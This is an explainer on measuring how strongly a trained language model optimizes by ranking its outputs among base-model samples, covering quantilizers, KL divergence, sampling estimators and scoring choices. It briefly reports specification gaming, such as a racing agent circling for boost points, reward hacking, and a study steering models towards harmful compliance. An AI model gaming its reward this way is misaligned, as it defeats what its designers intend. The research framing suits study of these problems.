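# Measuring optimization strength by where a model's choices fall in a reference distribution

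## What does it mean to measure optimization against a reference distribution?

An optimizer is a system that steers outcomes towards the ones it ranks highly, and some optimizers do this more strongly than others. Suppose a trained AI model writes a program that runs unusually fast. We can't tell from the program alone whether the model settled for one good option among many or tried to find the best option it could reach. A *maximizer* takes the option with the highest score, while a *satisficer* takes any option whose score clears a threshold and then stops looking.

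Mild optimization means stopping at good but ordinary options, while strong optimization means pushing towards the highest possible score. People who work on AI safety care about the difference because the score is usually a rough stand-in for what the designer wants. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a learning system trained on the boat-racing game Coastrunners that got its top score by going round in a small circle and repeatedly hitting the same boost, without finishing the race. Ordinary racing presumably earns a decent score too, but the circling scored higher without doing what the designer wanted.

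The systems measured this way are mostly language models. A *policy* is a rule that gives probabilities to possible outputs for each input, so a language model with a fixed way of sampling its text is a policy. A *base model* is a language model that has learned to predict a large body of text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or earn reward. An *instruct model* has been further trained to follow instructions. Developers often then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces outputs, a reward function scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. If they keep the earlier model, they can measure how unusual the new model's choices would have been coming from the old one.

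The old model then supplies the *reference distribution*, the distribution of choices we compare the policy's choices with, and is the *reference policy*. A population of people can also supply a reference distribution. The comparison can be a rank, which is the fraction of the reference's samples that score at least as well as a given output. It can also be a divergence, which measures how far the whole distribution of outputs has moved from the reference, regardless of whether the outputs are better or worse.

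### Bits of optimization

The rank measure goes back to *Measuring Optimization Power*, a 2008 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality. Given a preference ordering over outcomes, the measure is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) gives an example with eight outcomes. If a system achieves the second best, two of the eight are at least as good, so the fraction is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0.

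The measure uses a logarithm because the fractions get tiny very fast. Yudkowsky points out that it would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. The logarithm also lets scores on independent tasks add up, so 2 bits on one and 3 bits on another make 5 bits for the pair.

But counting outcomes doesn't work when there are infinitely many, because there is no finite total to divide by. Even a finite list can be padded to inflate the score. A program that picks the cheapest of eight flights scores 3 bits, but if we add 8,184 flights too expensive for anyone to book, the same choice scores 13. The problem is larger for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, the best string of 100 word-pieces would score about 1,560 bits. Almost all such strings are gibberish, so any readable paragraph would get a large share of those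 bits just for being readable.

A probability distribution fixes this by weighting each outcome by how likely it is without the optimizer. The absurd flights then carry almost no weight, and adding them changes almost nothing. The fraction becomes the *tail fraction*: the probability that a sample from the reference scores at least as well as the output in question. Write $s$ for the scoring function, which orders outputs from worse to better. The *bits of optimization* in an output $y$ are

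$$\text{bits}(y) = -\log_2 \Pr_{y' \sim \text{ref}}\big[\,s(y') \ge s(y)\,\big].$$

One in 1,024 is 10 bits, and one in a million is 19.9.

Yudkowsky had already allowed for this with a prior measure that gives the "unoptimized probabilities", and had noticed that the baseline need not be random noise. A person judging a solution assigns high probability to whatever people find obvious, so the bits count only what "would take us some effort". A base model is a similar baseline. It can already write grammatical English and passable code, so a trained model's ability to do the same doesn't count as optimization.

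Some readers of MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel disliked having a baseline at all. One complained that if you know exactly how an optimizer works, its success stops surprising you, so it seems to count as less of an optimizer. Alex Altair, a researcher on the theory of optimization, replied that the measure is how surprising it would be to find the world this far up the ordering if you believed there was no optimizer. Another commenter thought that choosing the default distribution was the entire problem. You are more likely to find a taco in Berkeley than in a desert, and deciding how much more likely also decides how hard the taco was to get. A base model provides a definite default, since anyone with the model can compute its probabilities regardless of what they know about the trained policy, though it may not be the right one.

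### From imitation to maximization

A satisficer may choose any option that clears a threshold, including the most extreme one, so it isn't necessarily a mild optimizer. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a stricter alternative, the *quantilizer*. According to *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of her work, a quantilizer picks a random action from the top n% of some distribution, sorted by expected utility. The distribution might consist of actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them.

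Carey calls this fraction the leniency and writes it as $q$. With the same eight outcomes, equally likely under the reference, and $q = 1/4$, the quantilizer picks the best or the second best, each with probability 1/2. Each had probability 1/8 under the reference, so each is now four times as likely, a factor of $1/q$. In general, the quantilizer makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the reference, and Taylor used this to bound the quantilizer's expected cost.

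The quantilizer is useful for measurement, even to someone who never means to build one, because its parameter $q$ puts mild and strong optimization on one scale. At $q = 1$ it reproduces the reference distribution exactly, which is imitation. As $q$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches the best action that the reference ever takes, which is maximization within the reference's repertoire. One can then ask which value of $q$ most closely matches a trained model's behaviour. Any fault in the reference will affect the answer. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, raises the concern of where a quantilizer's "trusted" distribution would come from.

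### One good output may be luck

A model's output that ranks at one in 1,024 among samples from the base model scores 10 bits, but the base model itself produces such an output once in every 1,024 draws on average. Among 1,000 outputs from the base model, there is a 62% chance that at least one reaches 10 bits, so somebody who searches that many outputs for a striking example will usually find one.

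So the evidence has to come from the ranks of many outputs together. If a policy copies its reference, its tail fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 (ignoring ties), because a tenth of the reference's samples fall in its own top tenth, and likewise for every other fraction. Such a policy averages 1.44 bits, not zero. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ has tail fractions spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 and averages 4.76 bits. A maximizer's outputs all rank at the very top.

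The average alone can mislead, because a policy that isn't mild can have almost the same average as that quantilizer. For example, a policy that samples from the reference distribution nine times in ten and reaches 35 bits the tenth time averages 4.80 bits.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared the tail fraction to a p-value, which also measures how often chance alone would do at least this well. If we knew in advance that any optimizer at work would reach at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome would be evidence *against* an optimizer, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries. The strength of the evidence depends on how probable the observed ranks are under each hypothesis. Twenty independent outputs scattered evenly across the top tenth almost rule out imitation, which would put all twenty there with probability $10^{-20}$. They are also evidence against a maximizer, which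 would have put all twenty at the very top.

### Divergence: distance without a direction

The second kind of measure needs no scoring function. For any output, the *density ratio* is the policy's probability of that output divided by the reference's. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, is the average of the logarithm of that ratio over the policy's own outputs. With $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference,

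$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The divergence is in *nats* if computed with natural logarithms and in bits if computed with base-2 logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and infinite if the policy ever produces something that has probability zero under the reference. Swapping the two distributions generally changes its value.

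It is easy to confuse this with the rank measure, especially since both can come in bits. The eight equally likely outcomes show how far apart they can be:

| Policy | Average rank (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the reference | 1.09 | 0 |
| Quantilizer with q = 1/4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Always picks the best | 3 | 3 |
| Always picks the second best | 2 | 3 |
| Always picks the worst | 0 | 3 |

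Copying the reference distribution scores 1.09 bits here instead of 1.44 because the scale is coarse, with only eight outcomes. A policy that always picks the worst outcome has the same KL divergence from the reference as one that always picks the best. KL divergence measures how much training has changed the policy, but showing whether the change was for better or worse requires a separate measure.

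### Two early objections

The first complaint about Yudkowsky's measure was that it ignores effort. Tim Tyler, commenting on the 2008 post, objected that the measure doesn't refer to the number of trials. In the discussion *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), an objector similarly argued that the measure gives "a brain-dead algorithm full marks", because exhaustive search, which tries every option in turn, would get the highest possible score.

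The reply in that thread was that the measure scores the outcome achieved, so resources count indirectly. An exhaustive searcher given one year to produce something will probably produce nothing and earn no credit. The objector granted most of this but noted that ten minutes of search and ten years of search would then get different scores, so somebody has to specify the limits. The respondent agreed, and said that the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, rather than to an algorithm in the abstract.

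That seems right as a defence of the definition, but it means that bits are a poor guide to sophistication. Another participant compared subtraction with finding values that make a logical formula true, which is a very hard problem. If the two tasks are set up so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either, a pocket calculator scores as many bits as a machine that solves hard logic puzzles. Yudkowsky never equated optimization power with sophistication; the original post defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", with efficiency as a separate ingredient. The gap between power and effort matters in practice for language models. Somebody can draw 1,023 samples from a base model and keep the one with the highest score, which is called *best-of-n*, and the winner's tail fraction will average one in 1,024. A trained model might reach the same rank in a single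 draw, and the rank alone wouldn't show which method produced the output.

The other objection is that the measure uses only the order of outcomes. Second place out of three earns 0.58 bits whether it is nearly as good as first place or barely better than last, and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel think it should earn more when it is nearly as good as first. They therefore looked for a version that uses utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is. But utilities have no natural zero or unit. Doubling them all, or adding a hundred to each, leaves the preferences they describe unchanged, so a measure that changes when you do this depends partly on an arbitrary choice of zero or unit. A construction by the researcher John Wentworth has this defect when read as a measure of optimization. It turns a utility function into a probability distribution, and the extra bits that one action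 has over another equal its extra utility, so doubling the utilities doubles the difference in bits.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's own attempt measures each outcome's utility relative to the worst outcome, then calculates what share of the reference distribution's expected surplus comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The result doesn't depend on the utility function's units or zero point, but it does depend on the worst outcome, even if that outcome has no chance of happening. For example, if three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 9 and 10, achieving the best scores 0.93 bits. Adding a disaster with utility −1,000 and zero probability raises that score to 1.58 bits. As the disaster gets worse, the score approaches the value based only on the outcomes' order, rather than becoming arbitrarily low as they describe. Either way, an impossible outcome changes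 the score, and they abandoned the attempt.

Altair answered that optimization concerns only the ordering of states. An agent needs numerical values only if it has to choose between gambles. For example, if the states are ordered A < B < C < D < E, the ordering doesn't determine whether a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D is better than a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E.

A trained model's outputs are a gamble in this sense, so the difficulty returns when we average their ranks. If the five states are equally likely under the reference, the gamble on D averages 1.02 bits and the gamble on E averages 1.39. These averages favor the gamble on E, but they put rarity in the place of value. E counts for one bit more than D only because fewer states are as good. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues along these lines that a reference distribution does turn an ordering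 into numbers we can average, but that the problem then becomes one of maximizing a value, which the ordering was supposed to avoid.

A much rarer solution may be only slightly better. In the 2012 discussion, one participant imagined a problem where every solution has a value between 0 and 1 and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit of optimization is enough to reach that half, and a hundred more bits can add at most 0.01. A system that achieves those hundred extra bits is optimizing very strongly for almost no extra value, which you can see only by looking at the scores as well as the ranks.

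## How is a model's output ranked among samples from a base model?

A language model has far too many possible outputs to list, so nobody can compute a tail fraction exactly. But anyone who can run the base model can estimate it by sampling:

1. Fix the prompt, and decide what counts as one choice (a whole response, say).
2. Take one output from the policy.
3. Draw $N$ samples from the base model on the same prompt.
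4. Score the policy's output and all $N$ samples with the same scoring function.
5. Count the samples that score at least as well as the policy's output. If there are $k$ of them, the estimated tail fraction is $k/N$.
6. Repeat with more outputs and more prompts.

Each prompt needs its own samples, because a score that is exceptional on a hard prompt may be ordinary on an easy one. The ranking also depends on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. At a low temperature, the base model usually repeats its most likely answers, so a good but less likely answer can look much rarer than it would at a higher temperature.

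### What counts as one choice

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. We could rank each token against the others the base model might have written at that point, or rank the finished response. For an agent that acts over many steps, we could rank its trajectory (everything it did) or only the outcome it reached.

The result depends heavily on whether we rank individual tokens or whole responses. Suppose a response is 100 coin flips, scored by the number of heads. The base model flips fair coins, while the policy gets heads 60% of the time. If we rank each flip separately, a head counts as 1 bit and a tail as 0, so the policy averages 0.6 bits per flip, only slightly more than the base model's 0.5. If we rank the whole response, one with 60 heads is in the top 2.8% of the base model's responses, which is 5.1 bits. With 1,000 flips, 600 heads would be about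 33 bits. A slight preference at every token can therefore amount to very strong optimization of the whole response, especially a long one.

Ranking tokens also requires a score for unfinished text, which usually means predicting how the response will turn out. Ranking outcomes gives two agents the same rank if they leave the same files behind, even if one of them cheated. Ranking trajectories avoids both problems but takes more compute, since a thousand reference samples of an hour-long task require a thousand hours of running the base model. The sensible default is to rank whatever unit the scoring function evaluates, and to state that unit along with the number of bits.

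### How far the samples reach

The number $k$ of the $N$ samples that do as well as the policy's output follows a binomial distribution, so an estimated tail fraction $p$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. If 10 of 1,000 samples do as well, the estimate is 1%, or 6.6 bits, with a standard error of about 0.45 bits. If only one does, the estimate is 10 bits, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 7.5 to 15.3 bits. The error in bits is roughly $1.44/\sqrt{k}$, so a larger $N$ reduces it only by producing more samples that do as well as the output.

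If no sample does as well, $k/N$ is zero and the estimated number of bits is infinite, but the data support only a lower bound. When the true tail fraction is $p$, all $N$ samples fall short with probability $(1-p)^N$. For $N = 1{,}000$, this drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds 0.003, so the output has at least about 8.4 bits with 95% confidence, with no upper limit. Each further bit doubles the number of samples needed. Showing at least 20 bits at the same confidence takes about 3.1 million samples, none of which do as well as the output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, make the same point about rare events in general: with $n$ samples, a probability far below $1/n$ almost always gives an estimate of zero, whether it is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

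Counting the policy's output as one of the samples gives $(k+1)/(N+1)$, which is never zero. If the policy copies the base model and there are no ties, all $N+1$ possible values are equally likely, which allows an exact test of imitation. But no output can score more than $\log_2(N+1)$ bits, just under 10 for 1,000 samples, so averages will underestimate a strong optimizer.

Estimating the average tail fraction takes far fewer base-model samples per prompt than estimating the tail fraction of any one output. If each of 1,000 policy outputs is compared with one fresh base-model sample, the share of comparisons in which the base-model sample scores at least as high estimates the average to within about 1.6 percentage points (one standard error). Only estimating the spread of the ranks requires many samples per prompt.

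The ranking needs a rule for ties. Suppose the score is pass or fail and the base model passes 30% of the time. Counting ties against the output, as the definition does, gives every passing output a tail fraction of 0.3, or 1.7 bits. The base model's own outputs then average a tail fraction of 0.79 instead of 0.5. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, average over tied samples instead, which would give a passing output a tail fraction of 0.15 and restore the average of 0.5. Breaking ties at random also restores the even spread of ranks that imitation should produce, but it arbitrarily ranks some passing outputs above others. Counting ties against the output is the cautious choice for claiming that an output is extreme.

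### Improbable outputs and high-scoring ones

An output's probability under the base model does not show how it ranks among samples, so looking up that probability cannot replace sampling. If each token in a 200-token reply had a probability of 1/4, the whole reply would have a probability of $2^{-400}$, yet half of the base model's replies might score better. The reply is improbable because there are so many ways to write one. Random characters are even less probable, and almost everything the base model writes will score better than they do.

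There is one firm link between the two. Every output is at least as good as itself, so its tail fraction can't be smaller than its own probability:

$$\text{bits}(y) \le -\log_2 \pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

An answer that the base model gives 1% of the time can score at most 6.6 bits, however good it is. For the 200-token reply, the limit is 400 bits, which is too high to be useful.

### Reading an "equivalent n" from the ranks

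An output's quantile $u$ is the fraction of base-model samples that it beats. Ignoring ties, the tail fraction is $1-u$. Sampling from the base model itself makes $u$ uniform, while a $q$-quantilizer's $u$ has mean $1 - q/2$. For best-of-n, the winner's quantile is below $u$ only if all $n$ samples' quantiles are, which has probability $u^n$. The winner's quantile therefore has density $nu^{n-1}$ and mean $n/(n+1)$. This density quickly concentrates near 1 as $n$ grows. Gui and colleagues point out that about half of the outputs that best-of-64 selects come from above the 99th percentile.

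We can also convert a policy's average quantile $m$ into an equivalent $n$, since best-of-n has the same average when $n = m/(1-m)$. This $n$ equals the odds that the policy's output beats a random base-model sample, so a policy that wins 90% of the time has an equivalent $n$ of 9. The unit is attractive because it is also the number of base-model samples that best-of-n needs to match the policy's average quantile. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) uses base-model samples in this way to evaluate publicly released text-to-image models trained with reinforcement learning.

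But an average quantile can hide as much as an average number of bits. One check is to compute the equivalent $n$ in other ways as well. The median quantile of best-of-n solves $u^n = 1/2$, and the average of $\ln u$ is $-1/n$, so each gives its own reading:

| Policy | n from the mean | n from the median | n from the average of ln u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.2 | 9 | 6.6 | 9.3 |
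| Copies the base model one time in five, otherwise picks its best possible output | 9 | no finite value | 5 |
| Same bell curve of scores as the base model, moved up two standard deviations | 11.7 | 30 | 10 |

The policy in the third row has the same mean as best-of-9, even though it goes to the extreme four times in five. Averaging across prompts can hide similar differences. A policy that copies the base model on half the prompts and maximizes on the other half has an equivalent $n$ of 3, which doesn't describe its behaviour on any of the prompts.

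The bell-curve row is closer to what reinforcement learning aims for. Training often rewards the score but penalizes KL divergence from the reference. The ideal solution, described in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025), multiplies the reference's probability of each output by an exponential function of its score. If the reference's scores follow a bell curve, this shifts the curve upwards without changing its shape, and the readings of $n$ disagree by a factor of three. If the scores are spread evenly, as they are when the score is itself a quantile, the reading works much better. Khalaf and colleagues show that best-of-n with a suitably random $n$ then achieves the same average reward as the ideal solution with at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence.

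A different quantity can also be mistaken for an equivalent $n$. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) studies models that write programs to draw pictures. It compares the best of $N$ samples from an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved early in training, with the best of $N$ from later checkpoints. A straight-line fit predicts that the later checkpoints' lead vanishes between $10^6$ and $10^8$ samples, and the paper concludes that matching the benefits of training would take about a million candidates. But at that point both models have drawn the same number of samples. To find the equivalent $n$ of a *single* output from the later model, we should compare that output with the early model's best of $N$, which will match it at a smaller $N$.

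### Two training methods that rely on ranks

Some training methods reward a model for its rank among reference samples, and they get by with surprisingly few. In 2024 Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, trained a model so that one sample from it would be about as good as the winner of best-of-N (the name stands for Best-of-N Distillation). For this they worked out the probability that best-of-N returns a given output. Let $p_<(y)$ be the probability that a reference sample scores strictly worse than $y$, and $p_\le(y)$ the probability that it scores no better. If no two different outputs have the same score, their formula simplifies to

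$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y) = p_\le(y)^N - p_<(y)^N.$$

The first term is the probability that none of the $N$ draws ranks above $y$. The second removes the cases where every draw ranks below $y$, since $y$ was then never drawn. For outputs that are unlikely to be drawn twice and aren't among the very worst, the difference is close to $N\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p_\le(y)^{N-1}$. The factor $p_\le(y)^{N-1}$ makes lower-ranked outputs exponentially rarer as $N$ grows.

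BOND estimated $p_\le$ by counting how many reference samples an output beats or ties. In experiments on summarizing news articles, it used 16 reference samples per prompt during training and 32 for evaluation. Sixteen is far too few to measure optimization, because if an output beats all 16, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it has at least 2.5 bits. It is enough for training because BOND's reward, which is essentially $\ln p_\le$, mostly discourages bad outputs, and a handful of samples can identify those. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 10th raises the reward by 2.3 but adds only 0.14 bits, while moving from the 99th to the 99.9th raises it by only 0.009 but adds 3.3 bits.

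Errors in estimating a quantile matter more when $N$ is large. Mistaking a quantile of 0.90 for 0.95 inflates the factor $p_\le^{N-1}$ by about 1.5 times when $N = 8$ and about 30 times when $N = 64$. So Sessa and colleagues kept $N$ small and repeated the process, since the best of two draws from a best-of-2 policy is a best-of-4 draw from the original. Ten perfect rounds would reach best-of-1,024. Their practical version compares each output with just two samples from an "anchor", a running average of recent versions of the policy. An output gets a reward of $-\ln 16$ if it is worse than both samples and 0 otherwise, which is correct on average for an output of median quality. These ranks are relative to an anchor that keeps improving, so measuring how far the final policy has moved up the original model's distribution would require sampling the original again.

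*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, or QRPO, uses ranks for a different reason. The ideal solution under a KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Rare, very high rewards dominate $Z$. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that with normally distributed rewards and $\beta = 0.1$, a reasonable estimate of it would take about $10^{40}$ samples. They replace each reward with its quantile among reference samples. Since quantiles are spread evenly under the reference, $Z$ is exactly $\beta(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$, with nothing left to estimate except the quantiles.

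At the start of training, QRPO raises the probability of outputs above a certain rank and lowers the probability of the rest. With $\beta = 0.1$, the threshold is a quantile of 0.77, so only the top 23% of the reference model's outputs gain probability. That share falls to 5% with $\beta = 0.01$ and 1% with $\beta = 0.001$. Therefore $\beta$ is similar to the quantilizer's $q$, although QRPO has no hard cut-off.

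Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference samples per prompt. More samples improved the results when the training outputs came from the reference model itself. When the outputs came from a stronger model, one to three samples did nearly as well, because those outputs lay in the sparse upper tail of the reference distribution, where extra samples added little precision. Low precision in that tail is fine for training, but the tail matters most for measuring optimization. The researchers acknowledge that quantiles become less informative once a model is far better than its reference, and they suggest updating the reference as training proceeds. This restores the training signal but gives up the fixed baseline.

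### Getting past the sampling limit

Importance sampling and extrapolation are the usual ways to estimate the risk of rare events, according to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026). Both can be adapted to ranks.

Importance sampling draws from a distribution that produces high-scoring outputs more often, then corrects for the difference. The trained policy $\pi$ is an obvious candidate. Draw $M$ outputs $y_i$ from it, and estimate the tail fraction of $y$ as

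$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)}{\pi(y_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\big[s(y_i) \ge s(y)\big],$$

where the last factor is 1 if $y_i$ scores at least as well as $y$ and 0 if it doesn't.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used this method to estimate how often safety-trained models give harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most likely next token, but with 74% of them at least once in 10,000 random samples. To find such answers faster, they sampled from a version of each model whose internal activations they had shifted towards compliance. The method could estimate probabilities near $10^{-4}$ from 500 samples, and it matched plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For ranks, a saving of that size would add 3 or 4 bits to what a given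 number of samples can measure, which is useful but not enough to get from 10 bits to 100.

The method assumes that the sampling distribution covers every relevant output the base model can produce. Suppose the base model can reach a score in 1,000 equally likely ways and the trained policy has learned only one of them. The estimate of the base model's probability of reaching that score will then be 1,000 times too small, which overstates the policy's optimization by about 10 bits. If the policy keeps a tiny probability of using the other 999 ways, the estimate is correct on average, but almost every run will miss them. This is a real concern with trained policies because *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* cites several studies in which reinforcement learning made image models' outputs less diverse.

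Drawing half of the samples from the reference guards against the worst errors, because no sample's weight can then exceed 2. But ways that only the reference uses will again appear no more often than in plain sampling. The correction also requires the probability of each output under both models. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, note that these probabilities are unavailable to anyone who can only draw samples from a model, as with some commercial services.

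Extrapolation fits a curve to the best reference samples and extends it. This is justified by extreme value theory, which describes the highest of many samples. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains that the suitably rescaled maximum approaches one of three types of distribution: Gumbel for light tails such as the normal distribution's, Fréchet for heavy tails, and Weibull for many scores with an upper limit. In the Gumbel case, the logarithm of the tail fraction eventually falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) fits such a line to its ten highest scores and uses it to estimate the tail fraction at higher scores.

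The tail may not settle into its limiting shape until far beyond the sampled scores. If the base model's scores follow a normal distribution, 1,000 samples show the region where tail fractions run from 1% down to 0.1%. On a plot of bits against score, a straight line through those two points gives an output five standard deviations above the mean 18.3 bits, but the true value is 21.7. If scores have a maximum, as with the share of tests a program passes, the line can also give a positive probability to impossible scores.

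Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on prompts designed to elicit dangerous chemical and biological information. Across their settings, 72% of forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This is encouraging, but they forecast the highest score at a known rank, and measuring optimization requires the reverse, estimating an unknown rank from a score. Their tail was also made up of prompts, each scored by how likely it was to produce the behaviour, and the outputs for a single prompt may be less regular. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the shape of the tail separately for each prompt because it varies. Each fit then has little data, because the estimators use only the small part of a sample that lies in the tail (*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, 2026).

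Wu and Hilton compared the two approaches on small language models, for events with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Importance sampling generally did better than extrapolating from distributions fitted to the models' internal values, and both beat plain sampling. They were also looking for rare inputs, so the methods may compare differently on rare outputs.

A learned quantile model shares information between prompts instead. Sessa and colleagues trained a copy of the reference model to predict, given a prompt and an output, whether a fresh reference sample would score no better. Each training step needed only one reference sample per prompt, and BOND performed about as well with the predictions as with counted ranks. The method assumes that what the model learns on some prompts holds for others. This assumption has to be stronger in the far tail, because only about one in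 a million reference samples does as well as an output with 20 bits. The test used BOND with $N = 8$ and checked the results against 32 samples per prompt, so it provides little evidence about ranks beyond the first few bits.

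## How does the choice of scoring function change the rank?

We need a score to rank an output among samples from a base model, but the score's units don't affect the rank. If we double every score or add ten to each, the same samples still beat the output, so its tail fraction stays the same. Gui and colleagues show that best-of-n also picks the same winner after any transformation that keeps the order. We can therefore compare ranks from different reward models, the neural networks that developers train to predict which outputs people prefer, even though their scales are very different. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten reward models the same question and the same one-word answers. One model's scores averaged −30.4 and another's averaged 0.03.

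Changing the order can change the rank completely. Suppose a trained model answers a question about a leaking tap in 900 words, and we compare its answer with 10,000 samples from the base model:

| Score | Samples that do at least as well | Tail fraction | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward from training | 10 | 0.1% | 10.0 |
| Second judge | 1,000 | 10% | 3.3 |
| Second judge, adjusted for length | 4,800 | 48% | 1.1 |

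The length adjustment subtracts the average score of base-model answers of about the same length. The second judge scored this answer highly mostly because it was long, so it ranks near the median after the adjustment. All three ranks are valid, but the first measures how far the model has raised its training reward, while the last measures whether it gives better advice than the base model does at a similar length. A figure like "ten bits of optimization" is therefore incomplete without the scoring function used to compute it.

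### A wrong guess makes a strong optimizer look mild

To measure how hard a model optimizes, the experimenter has to guess what it is optimizing for. A model trained with reinforcement learning may have learned to optimize for something that correlated with the reward during training, so the obvious guess, the reward itself, may be wrong.

Suppose the true target and our score both follow bell curves in the base model's samples, and a policy always reaches five standard deviations above the mean on the true target, which is 21.7 bits. If our score has a correlation of 0.5 with the target, a typical output is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on our score, or 7.3 bits. With a correlation of 0.2, it is 2.7 bits. With no correlation, the policy's ranks are spread evenly, the same as if it were imitating the base model.

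A low rank shows only that the model isn't optimizing *this score* very hard. A high rank is more informative, because a model's choices are unlikely to keep landing in the top millionth by a score unrelated to its target. But this holds only if we chose the score in advance.

### Choosing the score after seeing the output

For any output, we can write a score that gives it 1 and everything else 0. Under that score, the 200-token reply from the previous section gets its full 400 bits, even if the base model wrote it. Trying many scores can also mislead us, in a way that is harder to notice. With 100 unrelated scores, an ordinary base-model output has a 63% chance of landing in the top 1% on at least one.

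The standard correction (Bonferroni's) multiplies the smallest tail fraction by $K$, the number of scores tried. In bits, this means subtracting $\log_2 K$, so 10 bits found after trying 100 scores becomes 3.4. The correction is valid even if the scores are related, though it is then stricter than necessary. $K$ must also include the scores that the experimenter would have tried if the output had looked different.

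If someone invents a score after seeing the output, nobody can count the other scores they could have chosen. We can instead fix a language for describing scores beforehand, then subtract the length of the score's description, in bits, from the bits of optimization measured with that score. If no complete description is the beginning of another, the chance that a base-model output has at least $b$ bits left under one or more describable scores is at most $2^{-b}$. A score that singles out one 200-token reply usually takes at least as many bits to describe as the optimization it measures, so no bits remain after the subtraction.

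It is often simpler to choose the score using half of the outputs and compute the ranks on the other half. Gui and colleagues do something similar when they choose how many samples best-of-n should draw. They set the limit using half of the data and test whether it helps on the other half.

A participant in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raised the same worry about physical systems. If a ball rolling downhill gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, we could write a utility function that values the large hole more. But measuring the ball's optimization against a utility function taken from its own behaviour "gets a bit circular".

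### Pass marks, ties and false precision

With a pass/fail score, an output can score at most $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the base model's pass rate. A model's average therefore depends mostly on how hard the tests are. A model that passes every test averages 0.15 bits on tests that the base model passes 90% of the time and 6.6 bits on tests that the base model passes 1% of the time.

The ceiling also hides the difference between mild and strong optimization. If the base model passes 30% of the time, a quantilizer with $q = 0.3$ passes every time, and so does a maximizer. A hundred passes in a row would be enough to rule out imitation, but not to distinguish the quantilizer from the maximizer.

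Scoring rubrics have a weaker form of this problem. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, and an answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chasing the Tail* that excellent answers can easily tie with merely great ones. They had a language model compare the two best answers and write new criteria to separate them.

Reward models give continuous scores, but even these can tie. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) scored 3,854 sets of five answers and found an exact tie in 11.5% of them, because the reward model ran in bfloat16, a low-precision number format. In that format, possible scores are 0.06 apart near the median of 14.6 and 0.25 apart near the 95th percentile of 36, where we most need to separate outputs.

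Fine distinctions between scores can also be spurious. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, asked two reward models to score answers to "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". One gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, although both won titles that year. Jack Sock, who didn't win one, scored higher than Farah, at −18.8. The other model, ArmoRM, gave Djokovic the highest score of the six winners. If a base model named only those six, each equally often, a policy that always answered "Djokovic" would show 2.6 bits of optimization when answers are scored by ArmoRM and 0 bits when they are scored by correctness.

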